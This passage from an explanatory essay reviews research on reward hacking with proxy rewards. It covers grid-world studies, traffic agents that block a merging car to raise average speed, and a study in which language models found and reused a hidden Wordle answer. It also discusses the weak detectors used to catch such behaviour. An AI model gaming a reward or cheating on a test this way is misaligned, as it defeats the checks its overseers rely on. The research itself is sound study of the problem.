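Those experiments used small artificial worlds such as grids and trees. Karwowski and colleagues drew pairs of random rewards and blended them to make proxies at different angles from the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of cases the true reward rose and then fell. The decline was less severe for agents that looked less far ahead, which agrees with the earlier example of short-sighted agents escaping the trap. A decline was also less likely at small angles. That is true of typical worlds, but Marklund and colleagues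 choose a world in which even a tiny angle is enough to cause a decline. Neither group sampled rewards that people had written for a real task, so the 19.3 per cent is weak evidence of how often designers should expect trouble.

### Sudden shifts

The tipping point in the three-state model is a sudden change of behaviour caused by a small change in the reward. Pan and colleagues found sudden changes when the reward stayed the same but the agent became more capable. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing and Riverraid. They then varied the size of the agent's neural network. True reward fell with five of the proxies, and it fell abruptly with four of those five.

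In one traffic task, cars had to join a busy highway from a side road. The true reward was higher for shorter journeys, but the networks were trained on a proxy that was higher when the average speed of all cars was higher. Small networks slowed the highway traffic slightly and merged. Larger networks learned to stop the merging car altogether, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast. This is a failure of measurement, because the average speed can be high even when some cars never arrive.

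The two accounts therefore imply different effects of capability. In Pan and colleagues' tasks, a weaker agent is often safer because it doesn't find the harmful policy. Rehearsing forever takes no skill once the band has a booking, so a weak agent can fail that way as easily as a strong one. An experimenter could train agents of several sizes on the same suspect reward. If a failure appears only in the larger agents, exploiting the reward probably takes some skill.

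More recent work on language models also suggests that agents have to discover a loophole before they can exploit it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid a copy of the answer in the word game Wordle and let models play ten games in a row while remembering the earlier ones. The three models that cheated often needed several games to find the answer, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Repetition alone is therefore a poor sign of conflation, because these models repeated the cheat without putting off an unfinished goal.

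The accounts also differ on how far a good correlation protects the designer. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even when the proxy and the true reward were correlated, but not when the correlation was very high. In the band's world at a degree of 0.15, the day-to-day correlation is 0.99 as long as the band keeps giving concerts, yet the same proxy favours the worst policy. A designer who checked the proxy against a well-behaved band would find almost nothing wrong with it, because that band spends so little time rehearsing. Pan and colleagues compared whole runs instead of single steps, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

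Detecting the change afterwards is not easy either. Pan and colleagues tested three automatic detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector did little better than guessing, or worse than guessing, on at least one task. An agent that pursued the means and never reached the end would be easier to catch, at least for anyone who measured how often it reached the end.

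Adding training data is another way to tell the causes apart. Karwowski and colleagues cite experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023), who trained language models against reward models that imitated a known standard. The eventual decline was gentler when the reward model was larger or had more training data, as expected if the decline came from errors of generalisation. Conflation that comes from people's foresight should not shrink with more data, because more choices of the same kind only reinforce it.
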